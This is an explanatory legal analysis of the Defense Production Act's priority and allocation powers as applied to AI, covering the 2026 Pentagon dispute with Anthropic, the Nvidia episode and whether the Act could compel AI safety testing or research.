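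According to the law firm Haynes Boone's client alert *Defense Production Act Lapse*, federal agencies issued more than 2.5 million rated contracts and orders from fiscal 2018 to 2024, or about 357,000 a year. The Defense Department places most of them. Many are for physical goods, but Rozenshtein notes that the government also regularly gives priority to software and IT services. The government had earlier used priority ratings for the FBI's Terrorist Screening Center and, in 2003, used a DX rating to speed the delivery of satellite navigation receivers to British forces in Iraq.

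### When a supplier must refuse, and when it may

A supplier has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. It must answer in writing and give reasons for any rejection. An order for emergency preparedness can set a shorter limit, as little as 12 hours when a hazard is imminent and six hours when one has already occurred.

A supplier must normally accept a rated order. However, the regulation forbids it to accept an order that it cannot deliver by the requested date, a DO order that would delay a rated order it has already accepted, or a DX order that would delay a DX order it has already accepted. In each case, the supplier must offer the earliest date it can meet. It cannot refuse a rated order because of commitments to commercial customers, since rated orders are meant to displace them.

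A supplier may also choose to reject an order, as long as it treats its customers alike, if:

- the buyer cannot or will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or payment
- the order is for an item the supplier does not supply or a service it does not perform
- the supplier makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years
- the buyer, unless it is the federal government, makes the item or performs the service itself
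- filling the order would violate another Commerce Department rule or order under the Act or the related draft statutes

The list does not let a supplier refuse because it objects to the purpose of the work, expects a poor return or would have to postpone its own research. An AI developer that objects to a particular use of its model would have to argue that its restrictions are regular terms of sale. The Pentagon's 2026 ultimatum to Anthropic raised the question of whether such restrictions qualify.

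The own-use ground could cover an internal monitoring tool or a model that a developer has never sold. Once sales begin, the ground no longer applies, and the developer must accept rated orders up to the quantity or share of production it sold in the previous two years, whichever is greater.

The last ground covers only conflicts with other orders under the Act and the draft statutes, so it does not help a company that thinks a rated order would make it break a health or safety law. Baker raises this problem in discussing President Trump's use of the Act in April 2020 to keep meatpacking plants open. He notes that when Congress wants one statute to override the rest, it usually writes that the statute applies "notwithstanding any other law". Section 101(a) has no such phrase, so a supplier has a good argument that it must still obey other laws while filling a rated order, although the government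 might claim that an emergency power overrides them.

All five grounds apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce". A supplier can rely on them against a contracting officer at the Pentagon, but Commerce can try to remove any of them.

### What happens to the other customers

Suppose a cloud company has 10,000 AI chips and rents 9,000 of them to commercial customers. The Defense Department sends a DO order for 3,000 chips for March, on the company's usual terms. The company must accept, but it can supply the 1,000 idle chips and take only 2,000 from its commercial customers, because the regulation requires it to change its schedule only when it can't otherwise meet the date.

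If a second DO order then arrives for 8,000 chips in March, the company must reject that date and offer the earliest one it can meet, because only 7,000 chips are not committed to rated orders. If the second order carries a DX rating, the company must accept it and postpone part of the first order. When two accepted orders of equal rank conflict, the one with the earlier delivery date comes first, regardless of which arrived first.

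The rating also passes down the supply chain. A contractor that needs goods or services to fill a rated order must place rated orders for them with its own suppliers, who must do the same with theirs. An AI developer performing a rated contract on rented chips would have to send its cloud provider a rated order if it needed more computing power for the job. The developer would need specific authorization to use the rating to buy new data center equipment, because the rules require it for production equipment and plant expansion.

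The government pays for what it orders. A supplier may not charge more for rated work than for comparable unrated work, or impose different terms. The Act's ban on price controls also stops the government from dictating a low price. These rules work well for a product with a price list, but it is much less clear what a company should charge for a service it has never sold. Baker calls the method for setting fair market value in an emergency "opaque" and recommends that Congress write clearer pricing rules.

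Only willful refusal is a crime, so a company that answers on time and relies in good faith on one of the listed grounds has some protection. It can also ask Commerce for an adjustment or exception if the order causes "undue or exceptional hardship". A company that thinks the order itself is unlawful would most likely comply under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order, according to Rozenshtein, who credits the point to Charlie Bullock, another writer on the Act and AI.

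Commercial customers who lose their place generally cannot recover damages, because section 707 shields companies from liability for anything "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order. In the cloud example, the company would owe nothing to the customers who lost the 2,000 chips. If it took 4,000 and sold the extra time to someone else, it would struggle to argue that the whole loss resulted from compliance.

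Baker thinks section 707 covers breach of contract but not torts such as negligence. The section never mentions torts, and he argues that courts would expect Congress to say so explicitly if it meant to displace state tort law. If he is right, a developer that delivered a hurriedly modified model under a rated order could still be sued by someone the model injured. Some makers of protective equipment had a similar worry in 2020 and appear to have delayed entering the market until Congress confirmed that a separate statute shielded them.

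### Allocation orders

An allocation order tells a company how to distribute or use its resources, whether or not the government is buying anything. Part 700 provides for three types. A set-aside requires a company to reserve materials, services or capacity for rated orders that the government expects to place. A directive requires it to take or stop a particular action, such as reducing production of one item or switching a factory to another purpose. An allotment sets the maximum amount of a material, service or facility that may go to a given use. For example, the government might use a set-aside to make a cloud company reserve 1,000 chips for future defense work, a directive to stop it from renting chips to a certain class of customer, and an allotment to cap the number of chips available for a particular kind of job.

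Commerce's policy in part 700 is to use allocations only when priority ratings can't secure enough supply for national defense, or when relying on ratings would severely disrupt the normal economy for a long time. Commerce also commits to spreading the burden fairly among suppliers. Each allocation order must give start and end dates for the action it requires, so allocations suit a temporary shortage better than a permanent rule of conduct.

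eCFR's *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order* (2026) requires a company to accept and comply with every allocation order it receives, at the prices and on the terms it used before. The rule has no counterpart to the five grounds for rejecting a rated order, including the one for items the company doesn't supply. A company that can't comply fully must immediately tell Commerce why, and must still do as much as it can until Commerce changes or cancels the order.

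The main historical example is metal rationing in the Korean War. From July 1951 until 1953, the government ran the Controlled Materials Plan, which divided the supply of steel, copper and aluminum among military and civilian users every quarter. Federal agencies received allotments and passed them down to manufacturers, who could use them to buy metal. Defense plants got the metal they needed, while makers of cars and appliances had to plan their output around what remained.

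Allocation became rare after the Korean War. Writing in 2021, Baker could find only one apparent use since then, the advance designation of civilian aircraft for military airlift. He noted that officials and companies had never had occasion to test what "manner", "conditions" and "extent" in section 101(a) mean, and he thought the breadth of the language might make presidents hesitate. There had been another use during the pandemic, however. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency issued a temporary rule that allocated certain protective equipment for domestic use. Rozenshtein writes that both the Trump and Biden administrations used the compelled-contracting and allocation powers to redirect medical supplies, vaccines and test kits. They did much of this through priority ratings. In the second half of 2020 the Trump administration used ratings 18 times to steer raw materials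 to makers of vaccines and treatments, and the Biden administration later relied on priorities and consultation in the same way. Baker calls this "soft" allocation, because the ratings determined who received scarce supplies without a formal allocation order.

The second Trump administration returned to allocation for metals. In July 2025, President Trump made the two section 101(b) findings for copper scrap and copper input materials, and authorized Commerce to require producers to sell some of these materials domestically. A year later, he made the same findings for minerals recoverable from waste and directed the Commerce Secretary to take "all appropriate action under section 101" (Trump, 2026, *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 101 of the Defense Production Act*).

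Commerce responded on August 6, 2026, with a directive allocation order that restricts exports of tungsten scrap and black mass (the shredded remains of lithium-ion batteries). Since August 27, American sellers have had to allocate 100 percent of their monthly sales of these materials to U.S. persons, according to Rosenbaum, Tabor and colleagues (2026) in *BIS Imposes Critical Minerals Export Restrictions on Black Mass and Tungsten Waste*. The order lasts a year unless Commerce extends it. Commerce can grant exceptions for hardship, when compliance would reduce domestic supply, or when a foreign plant will process the material and send it back. It aims to answer requests within 14 days.

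The government buys nothing under this order. It applies to ordinary commercial sales as well as rated ones and, according to the mining publication Skillings, to transfers to a company's own foreign affiliates. Commerce accepted public comments until November 4, more than two months after the restrictions took effect. The order is an example of the government using Title I to regulate an entire private market quickly and without a contract.

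The order is a narrow precedent. It controls who may buy a material that companies already sell, and it rests on a presidential finding that the material is scarce. It doesn't govern what a recycler makes, how it runs its plant or what it researches. A lawyer defending an allocation of AI computing power could cite the order to show that the allocation authority is still in use and doesn't depend on a government purchase, but would need other support for an order that controlled how a company used its computing power internally.

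### Making a company supply something new

Most rated orders are for something the supplier already sells. The Act is much less clear about whether the government can demand something else. Baker distinguishes whether a company must accept a new contract at all from whether it must accept one for a product it does not ordinarily make.

Baker finds the text ambiguous on whether the government can require companies to accept new contracts. Section 101 gives priority to performance "under contracts or orders", and "under" suggests existing contracts, but the section also refers to requiring "acceptance" of contracts, which suggests new ones. The government has the better argument that the power covers new contracts, because Congress would have had little reason to authorize compelled acceptance if it reached only contracts companies had already accepted. The regulation also requires suppliers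 to accept "every rated order received" unless an exception applies.

It is harder to say whether companies must accept orders for products they do not ordinarily make. According to Baker, the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security say on their websites that companies must. The best support for this view is that section 101 covers any person the president finds "capable" of performing the contract. A carmaker with skilled workers and an empty factory may be capable of making many things it has never sold.

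Baker objects that if Congress intended this, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". The structure of section 101(a) supports him, because it lets the government compel a company to accept an order "for the purpose of assuring such priority", meaning priority over the company's other contracts. A company that does not make a product has no other orders for it that the government's order could be placed ahead of. On this reading, "capable" describes a supplier that can fill the order in time, and does not authorize the government to choose a new line of business for it. Rozenshtein likewise thinks an order becomes harder to defend the further it moves from priority access to an existing product.

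The regulation lets a supplier reject an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", unless Commerce directs otherwise. The government can argue that this exception shows Commerce has always claimed the power to compel unfamiliar work. The supplier can answer that Commerce cannot use a regulation to give itself a power that Congress left out of the statute. If Commerce withdrew the right to reject a particular order, a court would have to decide what section 101 itself means.

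Even then, the parties could disagree about whether a product is new. When a buyer amends a rated order before production starts, the regulation does not treat "a minor variation in size or design" as a new order. This rule concerns amendments, but it suggests that a supplier can't treat every modification as a different product. A developer that already sells access to a model would struggle to refuse an order for the same model on dedicated chips, but it would have a much stronger case for refusing an order to build a different model.

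The best-known test of this limit came on March 27, 2020, when hospitals were running short of ventilators and President Trump directed the Secretary of Health and Human Services to use the Act to make General Motors accept, perform and prioritize ventilator contracts. GM had never made ventilators, but it was already preparing to produce them at a plant in Indiana with Ventec, a small ventilator maker. On April 8 the department announced a rated contract with GM for 30,000 ventilators at $489.4 million, and GM and Ventec completed the deliveries by the start of September. Ford also worked with a medical device maker, and the drugmaker Merck later produced Johnson & Johnson's vaccine under license. Baker concludes that the pandemic cases were settled one at a time. GM wanted to do the work and had a partner that knew how, so no court had to decide whether it could have refused.

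## The 2026 threats to use the Act against Anthropic and Nvidia

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which had refused the terms the Pentagon wanted. General Motors had been willing to make ventilators, so its case didn't test whether the government could force it to. The government never issued an order against Anthropic, but the threat is the closest Title I has come to a test against an AI developer, and it brought out the main arguments each side would make in court.

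### Two restrictions and a deadline

U.S. defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The fullest account of the dispute that followed is *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided one of the two lawsuits over it.

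Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its commercial policy. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not technically enforce them on the Pentagon's systems or see directly how the military used the model.

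In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum telling officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. According to Rozenshtein, they had 180 days to do it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave his reasons in emails to the Pentagon. He wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The Pentagon held that the government makes military decisions within the law, and that a supplier able to forbid lawful uses would have a veto over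 those decisions.

Hegseth and Amodei met on Tuesday, February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday to accept the clause. If it refused, the Pentagon would either declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or invoke the Defense Production Act. Before the meeting, a defense official had said the Pentagon was still talking to Anthropic because "we need them and we need them now" (Axios, *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*). Claude was then the only AI model on the military's classified systems.

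Accounts differ on what the Pentagon would have used the Act to demand. According to the district court, Hegseth threatened to make Anthropic provide its services without the restrictions. A senior official told Axios that the idea was to force the company to adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs, without any safeguards. Lifting restrictions on the existing model would mean changing a contract, while adapting the model could mean changing the software.

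Hegseth could not have carried out either version by Friday under the ordinary procedure. A supplier has 10 working days to answer even a DX order, the more urgent kind of rated order. The Pentagon can place rated orders itself, but only the Commerce Department can remove a supplier's grounds for rejecting one. An allocation of AI services would ordinarily come from Commerce too. Hegseth also spoke of designating Anthropic as essential to national security, but Title I contains no such designation for companies.

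### Exclusion instead of compulsion

Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing his department to designate the company a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it.

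Hegseth's announcement said that Anthropic "will continue to provide" its services for up to six months. This reads like an order to perform, but the announcement did not mention the Act or cite any other authority. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not cooperate during the phase-out. In court, Anthropic pointed out the contradiction in requiring it to keep supplying Claude while banning other contractors from using it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

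The formal designations followed on March 3, under two procurement laws. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, gave the reasons for them in a four-page memorandum. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation, that its terms constrained the Pentagon beyond what the law required, and that it had become increasingly hostile through the press. He also wrote that the company wanted an approval role in operations. He later said he was referring to a meeting where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get authorization for an exception to a restriction.

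Anthropic filed two suits on March 9 because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. It won in California on August 27. Judge Rita Lin held that the first law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers covert sabotage by an adversary, not an open disagreement about contract terms. She also found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it due process. By then the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could access a deployed model, and it conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with the company. The court issued a permanent injunction, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

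On September 25, the D.C. Circuit voted 2–1 to uphold the other supply chain risk designation of Anthropic. That designation was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training restrictions into a model counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that Congress had meant to guard against threats such as foreign sabotage, not against an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

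On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18. Such requests rarely succeed, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks this one probably will, because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court appears not to have ruled by early December. Until it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that defense contractors may also have to report their use of Claude on government work and stop using it there if told to.

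Neither court decided whether the Defense Production Act would have allowed the threatened order, but Lin did use the threat as evidence against the government. She reasoned that invoking the Act would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear that it would sabotage its own product. The government could answer that a supplier it distrusts is a risk precisely because it depends on that supplier. Similarly, the D.C. Circuit majority was not persuaded by evidence that the government had kept using Claude. Still, if an agency threatens in the same meeting to compel a company and to ban it, the company can cite one threat when it challenges the other.

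### The same model on new terms

Rozenshtein analyzed the threat the day after the meeting. He later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, but his reading of the Act is not especially favorable to the company. He distinguishes two demands the Pentagon might have made, one for the same Claude without the contractual restrictions and one for a Claude retrained to remove its built-in safeguards.

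If the Pentagon wanted only the restrictions removed, it would argue that it was asking for an existing product, because the contract would change but the model's weights and abilities would not. The government could then try a rated order, or it could rely on the words "upon such conditions" in the allocation power and argue that permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose is a condition of the allocation.

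Anthropic would reply that its restrictions are part of the service it sells, and that it does not offer anyone an unrestricted Claude. If that is right, the government is demanding a new product, which the Act does not clearly allow. The company could also reject a rated order on the ground that the Pentagon would not meet its regular terms of sale.

The facts later established in California help both sides. The two restrictions had been in every version of the military policy, which makes them look like regular terms. But Anthropic had already relaxed other restrictions for the Pentagon and agreed to drop more, which suggests that it can sell much the same model on different terms. The lack of technical enforcement also favors the government, because removing the two restrictions from the contract would not require changing the software.

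Charlie Bullock, who had written earlier on the Act and AI, thought neither side's argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein agrees, but thinks the broad allocation language arguably favors the government. That seems right for the narrow demand, though it depends on a power that courts have hardly ever interpreted. The government would also have had to use an allocation order or have Commerce override the company's grounds for rejection. The company could have resisted a rated order from the Pentagon alone much more easily.

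A defense consultant suggested to Axios that Anthropic could also argue that the Act speeds up production of commercially available goods, whereas the company was supplying custom software already tailored to sensitive government work. This argument is weak because Section 101 contains no such limit, and the government routinely puts priority ratings on orders for military aircraft, which are not commercially available.

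### A retrained model

A demand for retraining is much harder to defend. Retraining changes a model's weights, and Rozenshtein thinks a retrained model looks far more like a new product than the existing model does under a contract with two clauses deleted. The government's best textual argument is that the Act defines "services" to include the development of a critical technology item, so retraining Claude would be a service it could order. He doubts that courts would accept this, especially under the major questions doctrine, and notes that forcing a company to train its own values out of a model would raise unsettled First Amendment questions.

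He compares the demand to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. Apple could presumably have written it, but the company did not make or sell such software, and it would have defeated a security feature of Apple's own product. In one of the cases, a federal magistrate judge in New York refused the government's request, concluding that the government was asking the court for "authority that Congress chose not to confer".

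The comparison is limited because the FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a procedural law that fills gaps in the courts' powers and gives no independent authority to compel production. The Defense Production Act expressly lets the president compel companies to perform contracts, so the government would start from a stronger position against Anthropic than it had against Apple. The Apple dispute is still relevant because the judges were reluctant to read a general power as permission to make a company build something at odds with its own product.

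The Pentagon might have found it hard to keep to the narrower demand. In the California case, the government said it feared that Anthropic could secretly alter a model's behavior in advance to reflect the company's own moral and policy judgments, whatever the contract said. Deleting two clauses would do little to ease that fear. A buyer with that concern would want some control over training, which is the kind of order the Act supports least.

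The D.C. Circuit's ruling may also help a developer here, although Anthropic lost. The majority treated restrictions trained into Claude as changes to the product's design and function. The case concerned a different statute, so the ruling would not bind a court interpreting the Defense Production Act. But a developer could cite it to argue that a model with trained-in safeguards and one without them are different products.

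### Safeguards removed and safeguards added

These arguments apply whether the government wants a model to be more restricted or less. Section 101 lets the president set conditions that promote the national defense, and it does not mention safeguards. If "upon such conditions" lets the president order a developer to sell its model without a ban on surveillance, a later president can argue that the same words allow an order to sell a model only with a ban on helping to attack power stations.

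The objections to using the Act to remove a model's restrictions also apply to using it to add them. If a court accepted that usage restrictions are part of the product Anthropic supplies in Claude, then adding a restriction to a rival's unrestricted model would also create a product that the rival does not supply. If retraining a model to remove its refusals means building something new, so does retraining it to refuse more. The major questions doctrine would apply equally to both uses.

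The effect depends on which safeguard the order concerns. The district court described three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude: the usage policy, systems that detect and sometimes block harmful activity in real time, and the model's training. No court has ruled on an order under the Act concerning any of these layers, but the existing arguments suggest the following.

| Safeguard | Order to remove it | Order to add it | Stronger argument |
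|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Supply the same model without a restriction | Supply the same model with a new restriction | Government, narrowly, if it uses an allocation |
| Real-time monitoring | Switch off a system around the model | Install and run one | Depends on whether the developer already offers that version |
| Training | Retrain the model to refuse less | Retrain the model to refuse more | Developer |

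The symmetry is imperfect because the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on a product it was buying for itself. A safety order would more often aim to protect the public, so it would have to govern what a developer sells to everyone else. Priority over other contracts would not achieve that, and the government would need the allocation power. The best recent precedent for using it would be the August 2026 order on tungsten scrap and battery waste, which controls private sales but not production. A rated order for safeguards in the government's own copy of a model would be easier to defend.

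A developer that defeats an order under the Act to remove safeguards also makes it harder for a later administration to require them. This is awkward for Anthropic, because Amodei has called for regulation covering all American frontier developers, as CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* notes. He could consistently say that Congress should pass such rules and that the president should not improvise them from a mobilization law. Someone who hopes to use the Act for safety has a harder position to defend, because the Pentagon could also use the broad reading they would need.

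The D.C. Circuit's decision complicates any order that requires a model to refuse more requests. If trained-in restrictions can make a supplier a security risk regardless of motive, the Pentagon could treat a developer as a risk for adding refusals that Commerce required. The order's drafters could reduce this risk by getting the two departments to agree first, and by either exempting military versions of the model or specifying which refusals apply to them.

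### The report about Nvidia

The second episode concerned the leadership of the chipmaker Nvidia, not the content of a model. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on November 12, 2026, after reports about his private life, and the board voted on November 23 to reinstate him. The Washington Post then reported that Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, had discussed using the Act as leverage to get him back. They considered his leadership vital to national security, according to the Free Press Journal's summary of the report, *Pete Hegseth, Pentagon Officials Discussed Using Wartime Law To Pressure Nvidia Board*.

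The Act does not let anyone appoint a company's chief executive. One unnamed person familiar with the talks said the idea was to "force Nvidia to shift more of its production to military projects", which could have disrupted its production plans and cut its profits. In the Hindustan Times' *Pentagon denies Hegseth, other officials weighed using Cold War-era law*, an anonymous Pentagon official denied all of this, saying that the conversations "never happened" and that neither Hegseth nor his deputies had made any such proposal.

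The Act's ordinary rules would have hindered the Pentagon if it had tried this. It would have needed an approved defense program and a specific delivery date for each order. Nvidia would have lost control of its schedule and angered the customers it displaced, but it would still have sold chips at its usual prices. Bill Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Post that the law does not support tying the company up in government contracts.

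### Pressure without an order

Rozenshtein argued in February that Hegseth did not need to win in court, only to make a threat credible enough to change Anthropic's behavior. He quoted Baker's observation that "the availability of potential authority" can be enough to get a result through consultation. Other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work, which left Anthropic isolated.

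Neither episode is good evidence that such threats succeed. Anthropic refused within two days. It is unclear whether anyone told Nvidia about the Pentagon's idea, and a person familiar with the board's thinking said the board did not see the talks as a threat. According to Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law to force Nvidia*, Trump had also called into a board meeting to press for Huang's return, so the board was under plenty of other pressure.

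The episodes show why officials might prefer a threat to an order. To issue an order, the government has to choose a section of the Act, identify a program, follow Commerce's rules and defend its reading before a judge. A threat requires none of this. It can also be vague about what the company would have to do, and in Anthropic's case the legal answer depended on that detail. A company also has little to challenge until the government acts. Anthropic sued over the designations and the ban, which the government had imposed.

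A company that gives in to a threat may also be worse off than one that obeys an order, because section 707 protects companies from liability only when they comply with a rule, regulation or order under the Act. If Nvidia had moved chips from commercial customers to the military to avoid an order, those customers could have sued for breach of contract, and the company would have struggled to rely on section 707. Before changing anything, a company facing such a threat should ask for the demand in writing, including the section of the Act and the program it is based on.

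Members of Congress who objected to the Nvidia episode focused more on Huang's return than on the Act. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the decision to reinstate him "reckless" and said Nvidia's executives and board still owed Congress answers, while Senator Kirsten Gillibrand demanded public testimony from Huang and the board. But Warren is the incoming chair of the Senate Banking Committee, which handles the Act's renewal and is due to hear from Huang in December. She will be well placed to ask whether officials used the law as a threat, and to seek limits on such threats when the committee next amends it.

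## Whether an order under the Act could require safety research

The Pentagon threatened to use section 101 to have safeguards removed from a model. A government that wanted more safety research would have to rely on the same section, and its chances of success would depend mostly on how it drafted the order. A paid contract to test a model that a defense agency already uses fits the Act fairly well, but a rule requiring a developer to devote a tenth of its computing power to safety research of its own choosing, at its own expense, fits poorly.

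Nobody appears to have published a legal analysis of compelled safety research. The closest work is *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI on how far current law could support the licensing of advanced AI. It suggests that the government could in theory use Title I to allocate scarce chips to developers that meet licensing requirements, or to order other developers to prioritize different work over potentially dangerous models. It describes this as unlikely and as an "unprecedentedly aggressive use of Title I". Such an order also might not produce safety research, since a developer could drop the dangerous model and build a shopping assistant instead. The table's assessments of the four draft orders are therefore inferences from the statute and Commerce's regulation, with no court decision or published opinion to support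 them.

| Draft order | Buyer | Does the developer already supply it? | How officials would check | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test a model for a defense agency | The agency | Often performs it, at least for itself | Logs and repeat tests | Good, if the agency needs the results |
| Develop a new research tool | The agency | Probably not as a product | Progress reports | Uncertain if the developer objects |
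| Reserve part of a computing cluster | None at first, then the agency | Yes, if it rents out computing power | Count of reserved chips | Fair, for a cloud company and a limited time |
| Safety research floor | None | No | Audit of the company's own records | Poor |

### Research as a "service"

Both rated orders and allocations can cover services. In section 702(16), Congress defined "services" to include "any effort that is needed for or incidental to" several activities, among them the development, production or use of "an industrial resource or a critical technology item" and "other national defense programs and activities".

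To fit safety research under "critical technology item", the government would first need the president to designate large AI models as a critical technology. A critical technology item means "materials" that employ or derive from such a technology, and materials include "products". A model that a company sells is arguably a product, and finding out how it fails is an effort incidental to developing or using it. Calling a model "materials" is the doubtful step, since most of the examples in that definition are physical goods, such as minerals, metals and components.

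The government can avoid that step in two ways. It can rely on "industrial resources," which include services and processes needed for a modern defense industrial base and require no presidential designation. It can also rely on the reference to other national defense programs, which is simpler still because it requires only that a program need the effort. Safety research that a defense program needs would almost certainly qualify as a service.

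The computing equipment also falls within the Act. "Facilities" include buildings and "services relating to the use" of them, which covers a data center. The chips inside fit better under "materials", and rented computing time is a service. A developer would do better to argue about what section 101 lets the government do with a service, since it would gain little by arguing that its research or data center falls outside these definitions.

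### A contract to test a model

Suppose the Defense Department uses a developer's model to plan supply shipments. It sends the developer a DO order to find out, by June 30, whether an adversary could mislead the model with false shipping data. The order specifies 400 hours of specialist time and a report with full logs. The department is the buyer, the report is the thing delivered, and the work supports a military program. If the model changes every few months, the department could sign a standing agreement and send a separate order, with its own delivery date, for each new version.

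The Department of Homeland Security might order tests on a model it does not use, to learn how to protect the power grid from people who could attack it with the model. To justify the program, the department could point to guidance from the Defense Production Act Committee, an interagency body. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* cites this guidance, which allows the government to use priorities and allocations to protect against "acts of terrorism, cyberattacks, pandemics, and catastrophic disasters".

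*Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) responds to reports that the Trump administration was considering a review system for new models. It argues that the president would be "hard pressed to find a clear hook" in the Act for compulsory vetting of a model with little direct connection to a specific defense effort. This argument is convincing against a rule that every new model must pass a government review before release, but weaker against an order for defined tests that a particular program will use. The article also cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that Anthropic's Mythos model could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person 20 hours. An agency that defends networks has an obvious use for such results.

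The agency must need the tests it orders. Commerce's regulation, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, bars buyers from using rated orders to get more of an item than they need, or to get it earlier than they need it. An agency that ordered tests on every new model with no plan for using the results would invite a challenge. A testing contract also buys only information, so the developer could release the model before the tests were finished.

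It is less clear whether the developer already supplies testing. A developer that tests its own models every week would struggle to reject the order on the ground that it does not perform testing, even if it has never sold the service. It would have a better argument that it tests only for its own use, but that argument would be weaker if it had done paid testing for any customer in the past two years. An agency can avoid the dispute by writing the testing into the contract when it buys the model.

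The agency could check the developer's compliance by reading the logs and repeating a sample of the tests. The order should specify how thorough the testing must be, for example by setting the computing budget and stating whether testers work with the model's safeguards switched off, because a brief search will find few problems. It should not make payment depend on finding no problems.

The agency would also need people who can tell a serious test from a superficial one. Baker wrote in 2021 that a new computer science PhD could earn as much as $600,000 at a leading technology company. Section 703 of the Act lets agencies hire outside the normal civil service rules, but by his account it capped pay at about $207,000.

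### A contract for new research

Suppose the department wants a tool that can detect, from a model's internal activity, when the model is pursuing a goal its operators did not set. Building it would be interpretability research. This work fits the definition of services well, because it is plainly an effort toward "development". The department would be the buyer, and a defense agency that relies on AI models has good reason to want such a tool.

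The rules for rated orders fit safety research much less well. The president can require a contract only from someone he finds "capable" of performing it, and nobody yet knows whether the research can produce a reliable tool. A rated order also needs a delivery date, and a developer may be unable to give an honest one for an unsolved research problem.

The department could order effort instead of a result, such as six months of work by a team of ten with a written report each month. A developer with an interpretability team could do that, but the department could verify only that the work took place. If the first approach failed and the department wanted to try another, the developer could treat a significant change of schedule as a new order and might have grounds to reject it.

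A developer with no interpretability team has a stronger ground for refusing under the Commerce Department's rule, because interpretability research is a service it does not perform. The Transportation Department's parallel rule has a narrower ground, which lets a company reject an order for a service "not capable of being performed". A company that could do the work but never has would have a good objection under Commerce's wording but a poor one under Transportation's.

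Commerce could adopt the Transportation wording through a new rule, or override the objection in a particular case. Either step would still leave open whether section 101 covers work a company does not ordinarily do, a question that forced retraining also raises.

Universities also do much of this research. Baker thinks the Act's broad definition of "person" probably covers them, but notes that Commerce's regulations on priorities and on surveys differ in whether they expressly include academic institutions. He thinks an attempt to prioritize academic work outside an existing grant or contract could lead to litigation over academic freedom.

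The government can avoid most of these problems by hiring a laboratory that wants the work and giving the contract a priority rating. If the laboratory needs more computing power, the rating extends to its order from a cloud provider. The only unwilling party is then the cloud provider, which already sells computing power.

### Reserving part of a cluster

A set-aside would let the government secure computing power before it has a particular project. For example, a Commerce order might require a company with 100,000 AI chips to reserve 10,000 for one year of government-ordered safety work.

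The Code of Federal Regulations' *Allocation Actions*, which contains Commerce's rules as of July 2026, requires a written plan before an allocation. The plan must include the determination that the program promotes national defense, the specific objective, the percentage or quantity of capacity for each purpose, the effect on existing orders and the civilian market, and the expected duration. "Testing models that the Defense Department will deploy this year" would be a much better objective than "making AI safer," which is vague.

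Commerce would also have to explain why rated orders were not enough. This is difficult when cloud companies rent out chips by the hour, since a rated order would put the agency at the front of the queue. Its strongest case would be a large training run occupying a whole cluster for months. Removing 10,000 chips halfway through could stall the run, but the company could plan around the loss if the chips were reserved before the run started. Still, the regulation refers to "severe and prolonged disruption" of supplies for normal economic activity, and delays to one company's model might not amount to that.

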